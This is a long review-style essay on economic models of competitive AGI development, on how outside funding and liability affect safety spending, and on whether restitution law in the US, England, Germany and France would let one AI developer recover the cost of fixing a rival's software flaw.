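*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) concludes that more danger does not help, whereas it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In its model, two players choose when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. The first to deploy takes nearly all the gains, and a catastrophe hurts both players no matter who caused it.

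Suppose a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion and either player's deployment has a 10% chance of causing one. A player expects to lose $100 billion whether it or its rival deploys first, so only the prize affects its choice. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would not change either player's incentive to go first. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which players deploy despite expecting to lose by it.

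Tan's conclusion differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because their models use different assumptions about whether holding back can reduce the total danger. Tan assumes the rival will deploy by default, so a player who waits is exposed anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival may slow down too, and if both do, the danger disappears. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found stable cooperation where the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first, and explains that they modelled the choice before a race begins. Which model fits AI developers therefore depends on whether they can still observe and respond to one another, or whether each already assumes the others will go ahead.

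Tan proposes two remedies. The first makes the deploying company liable for both players' losses, which is twice what it would lose itself. The second makes the winner share the prize, so that the company that comes second loses less. Tan argues that liability can deter developers from risking even a disaster that no court would survive, because a developer about to deploy can't tell whether a failure would be limited or total, and it fears having to pay for a limited one. This depends on the developer expecting a court to hold it responsible and having the money to pay.

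### What makes three developers race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each motive adds to the pressure to race. Three developers each decide what share of their computing power goes to making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. The race runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer maximises

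exp(−H) · exp(−rT) · (Πp + B)

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens, which depends on H, the danger accumulated across the industry. The second discounts the stake because it arrives after T months. The third is the stake, made up of the company's own value B and a commercial prize Π, which the company wins with probability p. Arriving earlier than rivals raises p.

Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, so a month's delay can lower H. Gan calculates how much it must lower H before a developer will accept the delay. With N developers, the required reduction is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r measures impatience, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what is at stake. With Gan's values and three developers, this is about 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage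 points, and another 0.50 arise because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, since the other two bear the rest. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5. A common rule that set the same research share for every developer, and maximised their joint payoff, would require a reduction of only 0.25% a month, because the group has no reason to hurry for a prize that one of its members will win anyway.

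| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Each developer counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

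The 7.5 points depend on Gan's assumption that racing developers put half their computing power into research. Gan chose κ to produce that result, and acknowledges that the contest therefore accounts for whatever the other two motives don't explain. The contest's share also depends on how dangerous the race is. With a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in danger between racing and the common rule, but removing it after developers count all the danger they add closes only 39%. With a 25% chance, the figures are 69% and 20%, so averaged over the two orders, the uncounted danger becomes the larger cause. If the chance is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes racing developers put half their computing power into research.

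The common rule in the last row, at 0.06% of computing power, is close to a halt. The race still ends after 69 months because the stock of computing power doubles every six months. A government is more likely to achieve something like the 12-month delay, which leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

Funding more safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe, but developers respond by racing faster, which cancels part of the gain. If every developer raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, while developers raise their capability research from 50% to 75% of computing power. If safety research instead becomes a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe would be 63% at the old speed, but the developers speed up and it ends at 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. Most of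 the benefit would therefore remain if an outside funder paid for a better safety method.

In Gan's model, computing power for safety comes out of customer service, which adds nothing to a developer's payoff. The safety tax is therefore zero, and Gan has to fix the safety share because a developer free to choose would move all the customer-service computing power into safety. The model can explain why developers go too fast, but not why they would underfund safety.

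Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit capability research, so each developer gains as much from speed as before, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. It could lower the danger, within the limits of the figures above, if audits led companies to do more safety work. The model does not cover how well audits catch problems. Fudenberg and Koh's result on delays implies that audits might also help by giving rivals who could see the findings less reason to fear a secret lead. But Gan notes that the accord does not require companies to publish the findings.

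Gan also finds that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and each one's research would affect everyone's progress and everyone's danger in the same proportion. Spillovers usually reduce spending on the research that spills over, which here is capability research. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and their publications also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan does not model.

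### The number of developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) centres on the safety tax. Firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article by her university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win. This reasoning is close to Tan's cancellation.

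Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms they can also improve safety, but above it they make things worse. A subsidy for computing power could therefore be a sensible policy with two developers and a harmful one with six. The analysis also supports a cautious public project, which would offer a safer route to AGI and lead private rivals to take more care.

Gan gets a similar result without splitting a fixed total. Each developer keeps its own computing power, and a newcomer is one more rival from whom the others could win the prize. The share of computing power that each developer puts into research rises from 11% with two developers to 50% with three and 95% with four, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. If each newcomer also brings additional danger, the research shares can fall, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan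 calculated. Neither result is a full argument for mergers. Gan leaves out prices and demand, so the model can't be used to weigh the lower danger from having fewer developers against what customers would lose.

There is more disagreement about what one careful company can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, a company that convincingly commits to moving slowly and investing more in safety should expect its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize relative to the company's other value, and at the baseline figures a little restraint has no effect on rivals. When one developer drops to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two go from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the rule would bring if it bound all three.

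### Outside money and warning signs

Another argument against outside funding is that it can reduce what companies spend on safety themselves. Companies tend to spend more after a visible failure. If a foundation pays for work that prevents such failures, companies have less reason to spend, and total effort may return to what it would have been without the foundation. If so, outside money helps only when it exceeds what the companies would have spent after the failures, or when it funds work that has no effect on visible failures, such as research on controlling much more capable systems or on ways to verify a treaty.

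How much company spending a grant displaces depends on how strongly companies react to incidents. Suppose each $1 million of safety work prevents half an incident a year, and each incident leads companies to spend $1 million more on safety. A $20 million grant then raises total spending by $13.3 million, because there are 6.7 fewer incidents and companies cut their own spending by $6.7 million. If each incident led companies to spend $10 million more, the same grant would raise the total by only $3.3 million. The grant would displace its full amount only if companies spent whatever it took to hold incidents at a fixed level, and nobody has shown that they do.

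Tsoy's model supports a version of this argument that doesn't depend on warning signs. Firms in the model cut their own safety data one for one as free data arrives, so the total rises only when the free data exceeds what they wanted. The model fits frequent errors that annoy customers. Tan argues that smaller disasters will not deter developers because the winner still takes nearly everything. If so, warning signs would prompt little restraint, and outside money would have little to replace. But Tan models the timing of deployment, and companies might well spend more on safety after an accident without delaying a release. In Gan's model, developers speed up, which offsets about a quarter to a third of the gain.

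The argument also gives too little weight to the harm done by the warning signs. Spending after an incident comes too late for the people already hurt, so outside money that prevents the incident does some good even if it doesn't increase total spending in the long run. However, a dramatic incident might persuade governments to pass rules that grants could not bring about. A funder who expects this has to weigh the certain harm from an incident against a political response that may not come.

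The lesson for funders is much the same as for ordinary crowding out. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments and other institutions acting in the public interest to support alignment work that specifically reduces the risk of accidents or misuse, because alignment is also commercially useful. The forum post *When is AI safety research harmful* gives a simpler rule of thumb, that highly theoretical research probably would not happen otherwise and so adds to the total, whereas empirical research makes less difference. This rule is crude, because some empirical work, such as testing for rare and dangerous abilities, also has little commercial value.

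### Common ground and missing measurements

In each of these models, developers acting separately can do worse than they could together, even before counting the harm to the public. Fudenberg and Koh, Gan, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree that a developer gains more from slowing down when its rivals slow down too. They disagree about whether greater danger or one company's good example will lead developers to slow down.

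None of the three models described here in most detail covers the most basic case of shared safety work, in which one developer pays for research that a rival then uses. In Tsoy's model, the provider helps its customers but has no rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's, safety improves for free. In Gan's, racing developers each build up their own safety knowledge. They therefore cannot show how much more a developer would spend if the rivals who benefited had to repay part of the cost.

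The numbers in these models are mostly assumptions. Nobody has measured how much a head start is worth. Gan's figure for this depends on an assumed amount of racing, which determines only the product of κ and π, not their separate values. The 75% chance of catastrophe is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 25% alternative is another forecasting group's. The rate at which safety research reduces danger is also a guess. Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%. That is the AI Futures Project's estimate for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

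Companies could supply some of the missing figures. Contracts between providers and their customers would show how they split the gain from a safer model, and training experiments would show how well a provider's safety data carries over to a customer's task. A developer could measure the safety tax by recording how many weeks and how much computing power its safety work takes away from other projects. Records of safety budgets before and after incidents would help test the argument about warning signs. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened will still require judgement.

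## What courts allow a person who performs another's duty to recover

Unlike the developers in those models, a real company can sometimes recover the cost of work that benefited someone else. But English and American law both start from the volunteer rule. Under section 2 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third), nobody owes restitution for an unrequested benefit that someone voluntarily provided, unless the circumstances justified providing it without a contract.

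### Why volunteers go unpaid

Priel's *In Defence of Quasi-Contract* gives the example of someone who paints a house while the owner is away, wrongly believing that she ordered the work. The owner owes nothing, even if the house is now worth more and she was about to have it painted the same colour. Money sent by mistake is different, because the recipient can return it and be where she was before. The homeowner can't return the paint, so making her pay would force a contract on her. Priel adds that the rule deters people from doing work nobody ordered and then sending a bill.

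Landes and Posner (1978), in *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers*, give an economic reason for denying payment when the parties could easily have negotiated. Suppose roofers are patching a house when a tree makes a large hole in the roof, and the absent owner has left a phone number. If the roofers mend the hole without calling, they should get no fee, because paying them would encourage people to skip easy negotiations. An agreed price is better evidence of what the work is worth than a court's guess. Two AI developers whose security teams can phone each other are usually in the same position as the roofers and the owner.

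People also often benefit from others' work without having to pay for it. Friedmann (2003) notes in *Unjust Enrichment, Pursuance of Self-Interest, and the Limits of Free Riding* that a theatre owner has no claim on the ice cream shop that sells to its audience, and that someone who publishes an idea without a patent or copyright can't charge those who use it. Chest of Books' *Incidental Benefits*, an extract from an old treatise, describes a quarry owner who drained a neighbour's quarry by pumping out his own, and a party whose experiments on patented inventions were useful to someone else with an interest in them. Neither could make the person who benefited pay.

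According to *Virtue is its own reward*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a claimant must show that negotiation wasn't feasible, that the recipient would certainly have wanted the benefit, and that a court can value it fairly reliably. An emergency surgeon can usually show all this, but a person who washes a stranger's windscreen can't. In one case the post describes, an employee of the brokerage Dean Witter invited a man to join a fraud on the firm. The man played along until he had proof, reported the fraud, and ended up in witness protection on a much lower income. He had saved the firm a lot of money, but the court refused his claim because he could have gone to the firm first.

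Legal scholars disagree about whether a person who watches the work and says nothing should have to pay for it. Priel discusses an example by the restitution scholar Peter Birks in which a homeowner sees a window cleaner at work, knows he expects payment, and hides until he has finished. Birks thought the homeowner should pay because she passed up an easy chance to stop him. Andrew Burrows, another restitution scholar, thought the cleaner took the risk that she would not pay and should bear the loss.

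### Work that someone had to do

A person whom the law compelled to do the work is not a volunteer. In *Gebhardt v Saunders* (1892), a blocked drain caused a nuisance at a London house, and the sanitary authority ordered the owner or occupier to deal with it before anyone knew whether the tenant's misuse or the building was at fault. The tenant did the work. The cause turned out to be a structural defect, which was the landlord's responsibility, and the court allowed the tenant to recover the cost from the landlord. The decision rests partly on a public health statute.

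In *Moule v Garrett* (1872), the court held that someone whom the law compels to pay can recover from the party ultimately liable if the payment discharges that party's debt. A landlord had claimed against the original tenant, although the lease had since passed to someone else, and the tenant sought the money from the new holder. The Court of Appeal applied this general principle in a dispute reported in Estates Gazette. A company called ESN could collect a service charge from either Thorn or BT. It sued Thorn, which had no defence and paid, and BT had to reimburse Thorn.

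Scholars disagree about why such claims succeed. *A Case for the Abolition of Legal Compulsion* (2003) argues that the usual emphasis on the payer's lack of choice is misleading when two parties are liable for the same obligation. An AI company seeking reimbursement from another is safer showing that both owed the duty than relying on the pressure it felt to pay.

The two parties' duties need not be identical for a court to allow recovery. In *Surrey County Council v NHS Lincolnshire Clinical Commissioning Group* (High Court, 2020), a council had paid for the care of a young man with autism after a health authority unlawfully declined to take a step that would have led it to pay. Edwin Coe's *Court allows private law claim for recovery of expenses* describes such duties as overlapping, since one body becomes liable when another fails to act. The council won, and a judge's lecture, the Courts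 and Tribunals Judiciary's *The relationship between public and private law* (2021), treats the claim as one in unjust enrichment. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Council wins High Court private law claim against NHS clinical commissioning group*, the council first claimed £1,571,431, but only £310,587 of that was recent enough to pursue.

In *Macclesfield Corporation v Great Central Railway* (1911), by contrast, the claimant could not recover. A railway company had a statutory duty to maintain a bridge that carried a public road over a canal. When the company refused to repair the road surface, the local highway authority did it and sued for the cost. The court treated the authority as a volunteer because it had no duty to repair that stretch of road. It made no difference that the authority had first asked the company to do the work or that the company had saved money by refusing.

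Courts can also refuse reimbursement to a payer who chose to become liable. In *Owen v Tate* (1975), the Tates owed money to a bank, and a former employee of Owen's had put up her property as security. To help her get it released, Owen guaranteed up to £350 of the debt without consulting the Tates. The bank eventually took his money, with the Tates' encouragement. The guarantee legally bound Owen to pay, but the Court of Appeal refused him reimbursement because nothing had obliged him to give it. A developer that voluntarily promised a regulator to repair other companies' software might meet the same objection if it asked them to pay.

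### Emergencies and duties to the public

The leading American example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyandotte Transportation Co. v. United States* (1967). In 1961 a barge carrying 2.2 million pounds of liquid chlorine sank in the Mississippi. Its owner, Wyandotte, made some attempts to raise it, then told the government it was abandoning it. The government feared that escaping gas could cause many casualties and demanded that Wyandotte remove the barge. When Wyandotte refused, the government raised it at a cost of about $3,081,000. Selling the chlorine and its containers brought in only $85,000.

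The Supreme Court held that the government could recover its removal costs from anyone who had negligently sunk the vessel. It rejected Wyandotte's argument that the Rivers and Harbors Act limited the government to taking the wreck and its cargo and prosecuting whoever was responsible. The court reasoned that otherwise a wrongdoer could shift the consequences of its negligence onto its victim, and the government would be financially penalized for doing its job properly. It called this a classic case in which someone had to act quickly. The court did not order Wyandotte to pay, because a trial still had to decide the question of negligence, and it left open whether every expense was recoverable.

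The court cited section 115 of the first Restatement of Restitution (1937), but its decision interprets the statute. Section 115 covered a person who performed another's duty without being asked, if the work was immediately necessary for public health, safety or decency and the person intended to charge for it. *Polluter Disgorges* (2022), an article on climate lawsuits, notes that section 22 of the Restatement (Third) is narrower because the work must have relieved the defendant of an enforceable obligation, so saving the defendant from embarrassment or a public outcry isn't enough.

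Some American courts have not followed this limit. *Polluter Disgorges* describes a 2009 decision in which a New York appeals court let the city pursue property owners for the cost of removing hazardous construction waste after they ignored repeated orders. The court held that the city's general duty to protect the public was enough to support its claim. In several lawsuits over asbestos in schools, courts accepted that a danger can be an emergency even if removing it takes a long time. However, the University of Vermont's claim was premature because the university had not yet removed any asbestos.

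Most of these claimants were public bodies, and a court may be less willing to let a company take charge of a rival's obligations. But private parties have sometimes won. Tettenborn, a legal scholar, cites people who recovered the cost of burying a body when those responsible had failed to do so, and a Canadian doctor who gave emergency care to a poor patient and recovered his fee from the municipality that had a duty to provide the care. *Restitution and the Rescue of Life* contrasts rescuers on land with rescuers at sea, who are in a much stronger position. A salvor who saves a ship or cargo from danger can usually claim a reward from the owner, even without a contract.

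It also matters whether the work discharged a duty or only protected someone's property. Woodward explains in *The Law Of Quasi Contracts* that performing a person's legal duty always benefits that person, who would otherwise have to do the work or pay the penalty. Owners have no duty to protect their own property and may not think it worth the expense. A developer that fixes a flaw a rival is legally bound to fix therefore has a better argument for reimbursement than one that protects the rival's trade secrets from theft.

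### Protecting one's own property and the common fund

Someone who pays another's debt to save his own property may recover the money, because he had little choice. In *Exall v Partridge* (1799), Exall had left his carriage on premises that Partridge and others leased. The landlord seized it for unpaid rent, Exall paid the rent to get it back, and the court allowed him to recover from the tenants. Under section 26 of the Restatement (Third), a person who spends money to protect property can recover from others with an interest in the same property. For example, a co-owner who pays overdue tax to keep a house from being sold can collect from the other owners. The quarry owner lost because the two quarries were separate properties and he would have pumped out his own anyway.

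The common fund rule also applies to self-interested work. In *Trustees v. Greenough* (1882), the bondholder Francis Vose sued to stop trustees from wasting a fund that secured his bonds and those of other investors. He recovered much of the fund, and the U.S. Supreme Court allowed him to take his legal costs from it, so that the other bondholders paid their share. The Court didn't let him charge the fund for his own time and living expenses. Later courts used the rule to pay lawyers in class actions. The rule requires a fund that a court can control, and safer software doesn't create one.

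The matching sections of the Restatement (Third) are as follows.

| Situation | Section | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Saving someone's life or health | 20 | The emergency justified acting without a request |
| Saving someone's property | 21 | It was reasonable to assume that the owner would want it |
| Performing another's duty | 22 | The duty was enforceable; for a duty to the public, the work was also urgent |
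| Paying a joint obligation | 23 | The claimant paid more than its share |
| Paying a debt for which another was primarily liable | 24 | The claimant was also liable, or paid to protect its own interests |
| Protecting property in which others have an interest | 26 | The expense was necessary |
| Recovering a common fund | 29 | Others share in the money recovered |

Owen might have done better under these rules because section 22 can cover someone who pays another's money debt if the change of creditor does not harm the debtor. The Macclesfield authority would have needed to show that the road repair was urgent. Environmental statutes sometimes give a clearer right to recover costs than any of these sections.

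### Managing another's affairs in civil law

Legal systems that descend from Roman law have a separate rule for this situation, called *negotiorum gestio*, or managing another's affairs without authority. In the standard example, a neighbour mends a burst pipe while the owner is away. She owes the owner a duty of care but can recover her expenses.

In Germany, sections 677 to 687 of the Civil Code govern such cases. Someone who takes on another's business can recover expenses if doing so served the owner's interest and matched the owner's actual or presumed wishes. The intervener must notify the owner as soon as possible and wait for a decision unless delay would be dangerous. Someone who meant the work as a gift has no claim.

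Under section 679, an exception that matters for safety work, the owner's objection does not count if a duty whose performance is in the public interest would otherwise not be performed in time. The Macclesfield authority could probably have recovered under this section if the repair was overdue and the public needed it. German law therefore helps someone who performs a duty that another has refused to perform more than English law does.

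French law gives the owner more control, because article 1301 of the Civil Code does not apply if the owner knew of the intervention and opposed it. Under article 1301-4, a person who intervenes partly in his own interest can still claim, and the two share the cost in proportion to their interests. Under the French law of unjust enrichment, by contrast, Friedmann notes that a person who acted at his own risk and for his own benefit has no claim.

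### Money paid on a claim against oneself

The voluntary payment doctrine is separate from the rule on volunteers. If developer B bills developer A for money that A knows it doesn't owe, and A pays to end the argument, A generally can't get the money back. By contrast, a developer that fixes B's flaw has paid its own engineers and wants B to bear the cost of B's duty. Fridman, in *Duress in the Canadian and English Law of Restitution*, similarly distinguishes being forced to pay the person making the threat from being forced to pay that person a debt that someone else owes.

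The exceptions differ too. Alexi, a legal research company, quotes Lord Reading's statement in *Maskell v Horner* (1915) that a person who pays without owing anything can recover if he paid under urgent necessity or because someone had seized or threatened to seize his goods. Courts have sometimes read necessity narrowly. In 1924 the High Court of Australia held that a buyer could not recover an unjustified payment to a wheat board, although both sides knew that refusing to pay would seriously harm the buyer. These cases do not concern urgent danger to the public, which helps a person who performs another's duty to recover.

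### Liability for careless help

Volunteers also risk having to pay damages. American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, but a person who starts to help must do so with reasonable care. Under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who takes on work needed to protect others can be liable for physical harm caused by doing it carelessly. The injured person must also show that the carelessness increased the danger, that someone relied on the work, or that the helper had taken over a duty that another party owed to the injured person. Work that meets this last condition is the kind for which a helper might want reimbursement.

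In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a barge ran aground after the Coast Guard let a lighthouse go dark. The government had no duty to operate a lighthouse, but the Supreme Court held that once it chose to operate one and mariners relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn that it was out. A developer that maintains a widely used safety filter might face a similar argument if it let the filter fail without telling anyone.

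Good Samaritan statutes reduce this risk, but they mainly protect people who give emergency medical help. The limit to physical harm is more useful to a developer, since most software failures only cost money or destroy data. Courts are less willing to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract.

### Developer A repairs developer B's flaw

Suppose developer B publishes a free connector that AI agents use to operate hospital software, and a flaw in it lets attackers take control of the agents. A regulator has ordered B to close the hole within 30 days. Developer A spends $2 million writing and testing a fix and helping the hospitals install it. B knows the code better and could have done the same work for $1.2 million. No court is known to have ruled on such a dispute between AI developers, so the conclusions about A and B are inferred from the cases and rules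 above.

A must first show that B had an enforceable duty. The regulator's order is enough under section 22. If B had only announced a voluntary safety policy, that would probably not be enough, unless the policy was also a promise to customers or another law required the fix. A must also have relieved B of the duty. If A's fix reached only half of the hospitals, B would still have to deal with the rest, and A could claim only for the part it had done.

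A then needs a reason for acting without a contract. If A told nobody, no attack was likely within the 30 days, and A's own systems were safe, A is like the roofers who didn't call the owner. It would probably recover nothing in the United States or England. In Germany, A could recover only if B would have wanted the help, and B would probably have preferred to spend $1.2 million on its own engineers.

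Asking first improves A's position, but how much depends on B's reply. If B agrees to pay, A has a contract and no longer needs restitution. If B says nothing while A works, the disagreement between Birks and Burrows applies, and A would be unwise to rely on winning. If B refuses and the deadline passes without an emergency, A would probably lose in England because of *Macclesfield*. On the same facts, A would probably have a weak claim in the United States, though section 679 could give it a good claim in Germany.

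After A has finished, B might also promise to pay. A promise to pay for something already done ordinarily isn't binding, but CALI's *The Material Benefit Rule* quotes a section of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts under which such a promise can bind as far as justice requires. The promise does not bind B if A meant the fix as a gift, and CALI notes that only a handful of courts have enforced promises on this basis.

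In the United States, an emergency strengthens A's claim more than any other fact. If attackers were already using the hole to shut down hospital equipment and B refused to act, the facts would resemble *Wyandotte*, except that A is a private company and has no statute like the Rivers and Harbors Act to support it. Section 22 does not limit such claims to governments, so A would have a good argument. If A could have reached B but didn't try, B would cite the Dean Witter case. English law is less certain, because the burial cases support A but concern a very specific duty.

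If the hole also threatened A's own systems, A would have a sensible reason to close it but not necessarily a right to payment. B could compare A to the quarry owner, who would have done the work anyway. *Exall* would help A only if A had to discharge B's obligation to free A's own property, and section 26 would help only if A and B had interests in the same property. French law is more favourable to A if B did not object. Under that law, if A had 30% of the total interest in closing the hole, it would bear $600,000 and recover $1.4 million. If the regulator ordered both companies to close the hole, A would resemble the tenant in *Gebhardt*, and B would have to pay its share or, if the flaw was entirely B's responsibility, the whole reasonable cost.

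| What happened | United States | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| A did not ask, and nothing was urgent | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Only if B would have wanted the help |
| B refused and missed the deadline, without an emergency | Weak claim | Probably nothing | Good claim |
| B refused during an attack | Good claim | Uncertain | Good claim |
| A's own systems were also at risk | Adds little by itself | Adds little by itself | Does not by itself prevent a claim |
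| The regulator ordered A and B to act | Good claim for B's share | Good claim for B's share | Good claim for B's share |

Even if A's claim succeeds, A might not recover the full $2 million. An American court could limit A to its reasonable costs, or to the $1.2 million that B saved. A German court would consider what expenses A could reasonably think necessary, which might justify a higher figure, though A could have difficulty charging for its own staff's work unless such work was part of its business. A should also say in writing before it starts that it expects payment, because B can argue that a fix announced as a free contribution to the community was a gift.

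A could recover its costs more easily if it were a paying customer of B and B had promised it a secure product. It could then fix the flaw and claim the cost as damages for breach of contract. In another case that Estates Gazette reports, a tenant did repairs that her landlord should have done and recovered the £14,322 cost. The court thought she probably had implied permission to enter, and that trespass would not have defeated her claim anyway. The same may not apply to a rival's computers, because entering them without permission can be a crime.

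Finally, suppose A installs the fix carelessly, and it stops the infusion pumps in one hospital. Injured patients could sue A under section 324A because A had taken over B's duty to protect them. If they won and the court also found that A was a volunteer, A would have to compensate the patients and bear the $2 million cost of the fix itself. A could try to make B contribute to the damages, since B's flaw was also a cause, but that claim would not cover the cost of the fix.

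## Whether wider reimbursement would lead to better investment

If developer A could always bill developer B for repairing B's connector, more flaws would probably get fixed. But A might also fix flaws that hardly mattered, and B might leave its flaws for A to find. Law and economics scholars have argued since the 1970s about when people should recover the cost of work that benefits others. The effect of a rule depends largely on which costs it covers and how the billed party responds.

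### Reimbursement in the three-firm example

Without reimbursement, the large firm pays $60 million into the pool and the others pay nothing. If a new rule lets it recover 40% of its spending from the other two, another $1 million costs it only $600,000. It then keeps paying until its own benefit from another dollar, 60/G, falls to 0.6. This happens at G = 100, the efficient level. The efficient share is 40% because the middle and small firms get 40% of the value of each extra dollar. If the large firm recovers a share r of its costs, the pool rises to 60/(1 − r).

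If the large firm can recover 50% of its spending, it spends $120 million. That is too much, because the last $20 million adds only $18.2 million of value for the three firms together. If it can recover 40% but expects to win its lawsuit only half the time, it expects to get back 20% on average and spends $75 million. A court could offset those odds by awarding 80% whenever the firm won, but the other two firms would then together owe $80 million each time they lost.

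The 40% rule makes the three firms $11.1 million better off in total, but only the large firm gains. It still spends $60 million of its own money and the pool is now $100 million, so it gains about $30.6 million. The middle firm pays $30 million and loses $14.7 million overall, and the small firm pays $10 million and loses $4.9 million. These two firms would have rejected the same terms as a voluntary deal. A court that worries about forcing people to buy benefits would fear this result, because the total can rise while most of the parties end up worse off.

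Most of the loss comes from refunding money that the large firm would have spent anyway. If the rule covered only spending above $60 million, each extra dollar would still cost the large firm 60 cents, so it would still spend $100 million. The other two firms would pay $12 million and $4 million, and all three would gain. Alternatively, the other two could pay exactly what the increase from $60 million to $100 million was worth to them. The large firm would then collect their gains as well as its own, so it would again stop at $100 million.

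| Reimbursement rule | Pool | Large firm | Middle firm | Small firm | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% of all spending | 100 | +30.6 | −14.7 | −4.9 | +11.1 |
| 50% of all spending | 120 | +41.6 | −24.2 | −8.1 | +9.3 |
| 40% of all spending, won half the time | 75 | +13.4 | −4.6 | −1.5 | +7.3 |
| 40% of spending above 60 | 100 | +6.6 | +3.3 | +1.1 | +11.1 |
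| Others pay what the increase is worth to them | 100 | +11.1 | 0 | 0 | +11.1 |

(Changes from the outcome without reimbursement, in $ million, before legal costs. Where the firm may lose its case, the figures are averages. Rounding affects some totals.)

The last two rules require a court to know what the large firm would have spent alone, and the large firm has a reason to name a low figure.

None of these rules accounts for benefits to the public. If the public's valuation of 400 ln G is counted too, the efficient investment is $500 million. The large firm would invest that much only if it recovered 88% of its costs, which would mean collecting $440 million from two firms that had gained about $85 million between them. Reimbursement among companies can correct free-riding among companies, but the public's share of the cost has to come from elsewhere, such as taxes.

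### Why the law treats benefits and harms differently

A company usually has to pay neighbours it carelessly harms, but they rarely have to pay for benefits it gives them. Landes and Posner think the common law is broadly efficient here. They compare its rules with an imaginary market in which competing rescuers charge only for success. The fee must also cover failed attempts, so if an attempt costs $1.5 million and works half the time, the fee has to be $3 million.

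In Landes and Posner's model, the rescuer's share of the value it saves equals the percentage increase in its chance of success divided by the percentage increase in its effort. If 1% more effort raises that chance by 0.3%, the share is 30%, and the rescuer of a $10 million ship gets $3 million. That fee is twice the rescuer's cost but far less than the ship is worth. Landes and Posner find that salvage awards at sea fit this model, but they still regard a forced sale as second best to a voluntary one.

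Saul Levmore's *Explaining Restitution* (1985) examines why the law treats benefits and harms so differently. Porat's *Private Production of Public Goods* (2009) attributes two arguments to him. One is that courts may overvalue a benefit. The other is that people's spending depends on their wealth, so even a fair price can force them to spend in a way they wouldn't choose. A start-up with $5 million in the bank might agree that a shared test is worth $1 million to it and still need the money for salaries.

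Porat offers another explanation. If a driver needed permission from each of 1,000 people he might injure, any one of them could keep him off the road or demand a high price for agreeing. The law therefore lets him drive and makes him pay for the harm he wrongfully causes. But someone who wants 1,000 people to help pay for a useful project may be able to go ahead with money from 500 of them. In the three-firm example, free-riding cuts the pool from 100 to 60, while a veto could cut it to nothing. This explains why legislators and judges might see free-riding as less urgent, but it does not show that they should leave it alone.

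### Porat's wider duty to pay

Porat proposes an expanded duty of restitution, under which people would have to pay for some benefits they did not request. It would apply when all of these conditions hold:

- Neither the market, the government nor an agreement between the parties can produce the benefit.
- There is little risk that a court will overvalue the benefit.
- Enforcing the duty does not cost so much that the rule becomes inefficient.

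Cooter and Porat (2019), in *Torts and Restitution*, add that the work must not have harmful effects that offset its value. The recipient would typically pay the benefit it indisputably received or its share of the reasonable cost, whichever is lower. In the three-firm example, the middle firm's share of the cost is $30 million, but the increase in the pool is worth only $15.3 million to it, so it would pay $15.3 million. The small firm would pay $5.1 million. These payments produce the last row of the table. If a court instead compared the pool of $100 million with no pool at all, the benefit would look so large that the cost share would become the lower figure, and the two firms would lose as much as before.

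The duty differs most from existing law when the parties can reach each other easily but cannot agree. Landes and Posner would deny payment if a phone call could have produced a contract. Porat argues that even five recipients who are easy to reach may each refuse to pay, hoping the others will, and that this refusal is itself a barrier to agreement. The three firms would therefore fall under his duty, as would a small group of AI developers who refused to pay for a common test and then used it.

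Porat would also drop the requirement, found in most of the present exceptions, that the payer must have protected something that already existed. If the owner of a fourth-floor flat persuaded the city to permit a fifth floor, Porat would let her recover part of her costs from other owners whose flats rose in value. The same reasoning would allow payment for a new safety benchmark. For doubtful cases, he suggests extra safeguards, such as a government licence before the work starts or a vote among the recipients. However, a vote could revive the free-riding, because a recipient might give its support only if it paid less than the others.

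### Eight ways to set the payment

Cooter and Porat sort the possible rules into four for harms and four for benefits. In one example, a doctor skips a test that costs 20 and would have prevented harm of 100. In the other, a builder spends 15 on a garden that adds 10 to the value of her own house and 2 to the value of each of five neighbours' houses.

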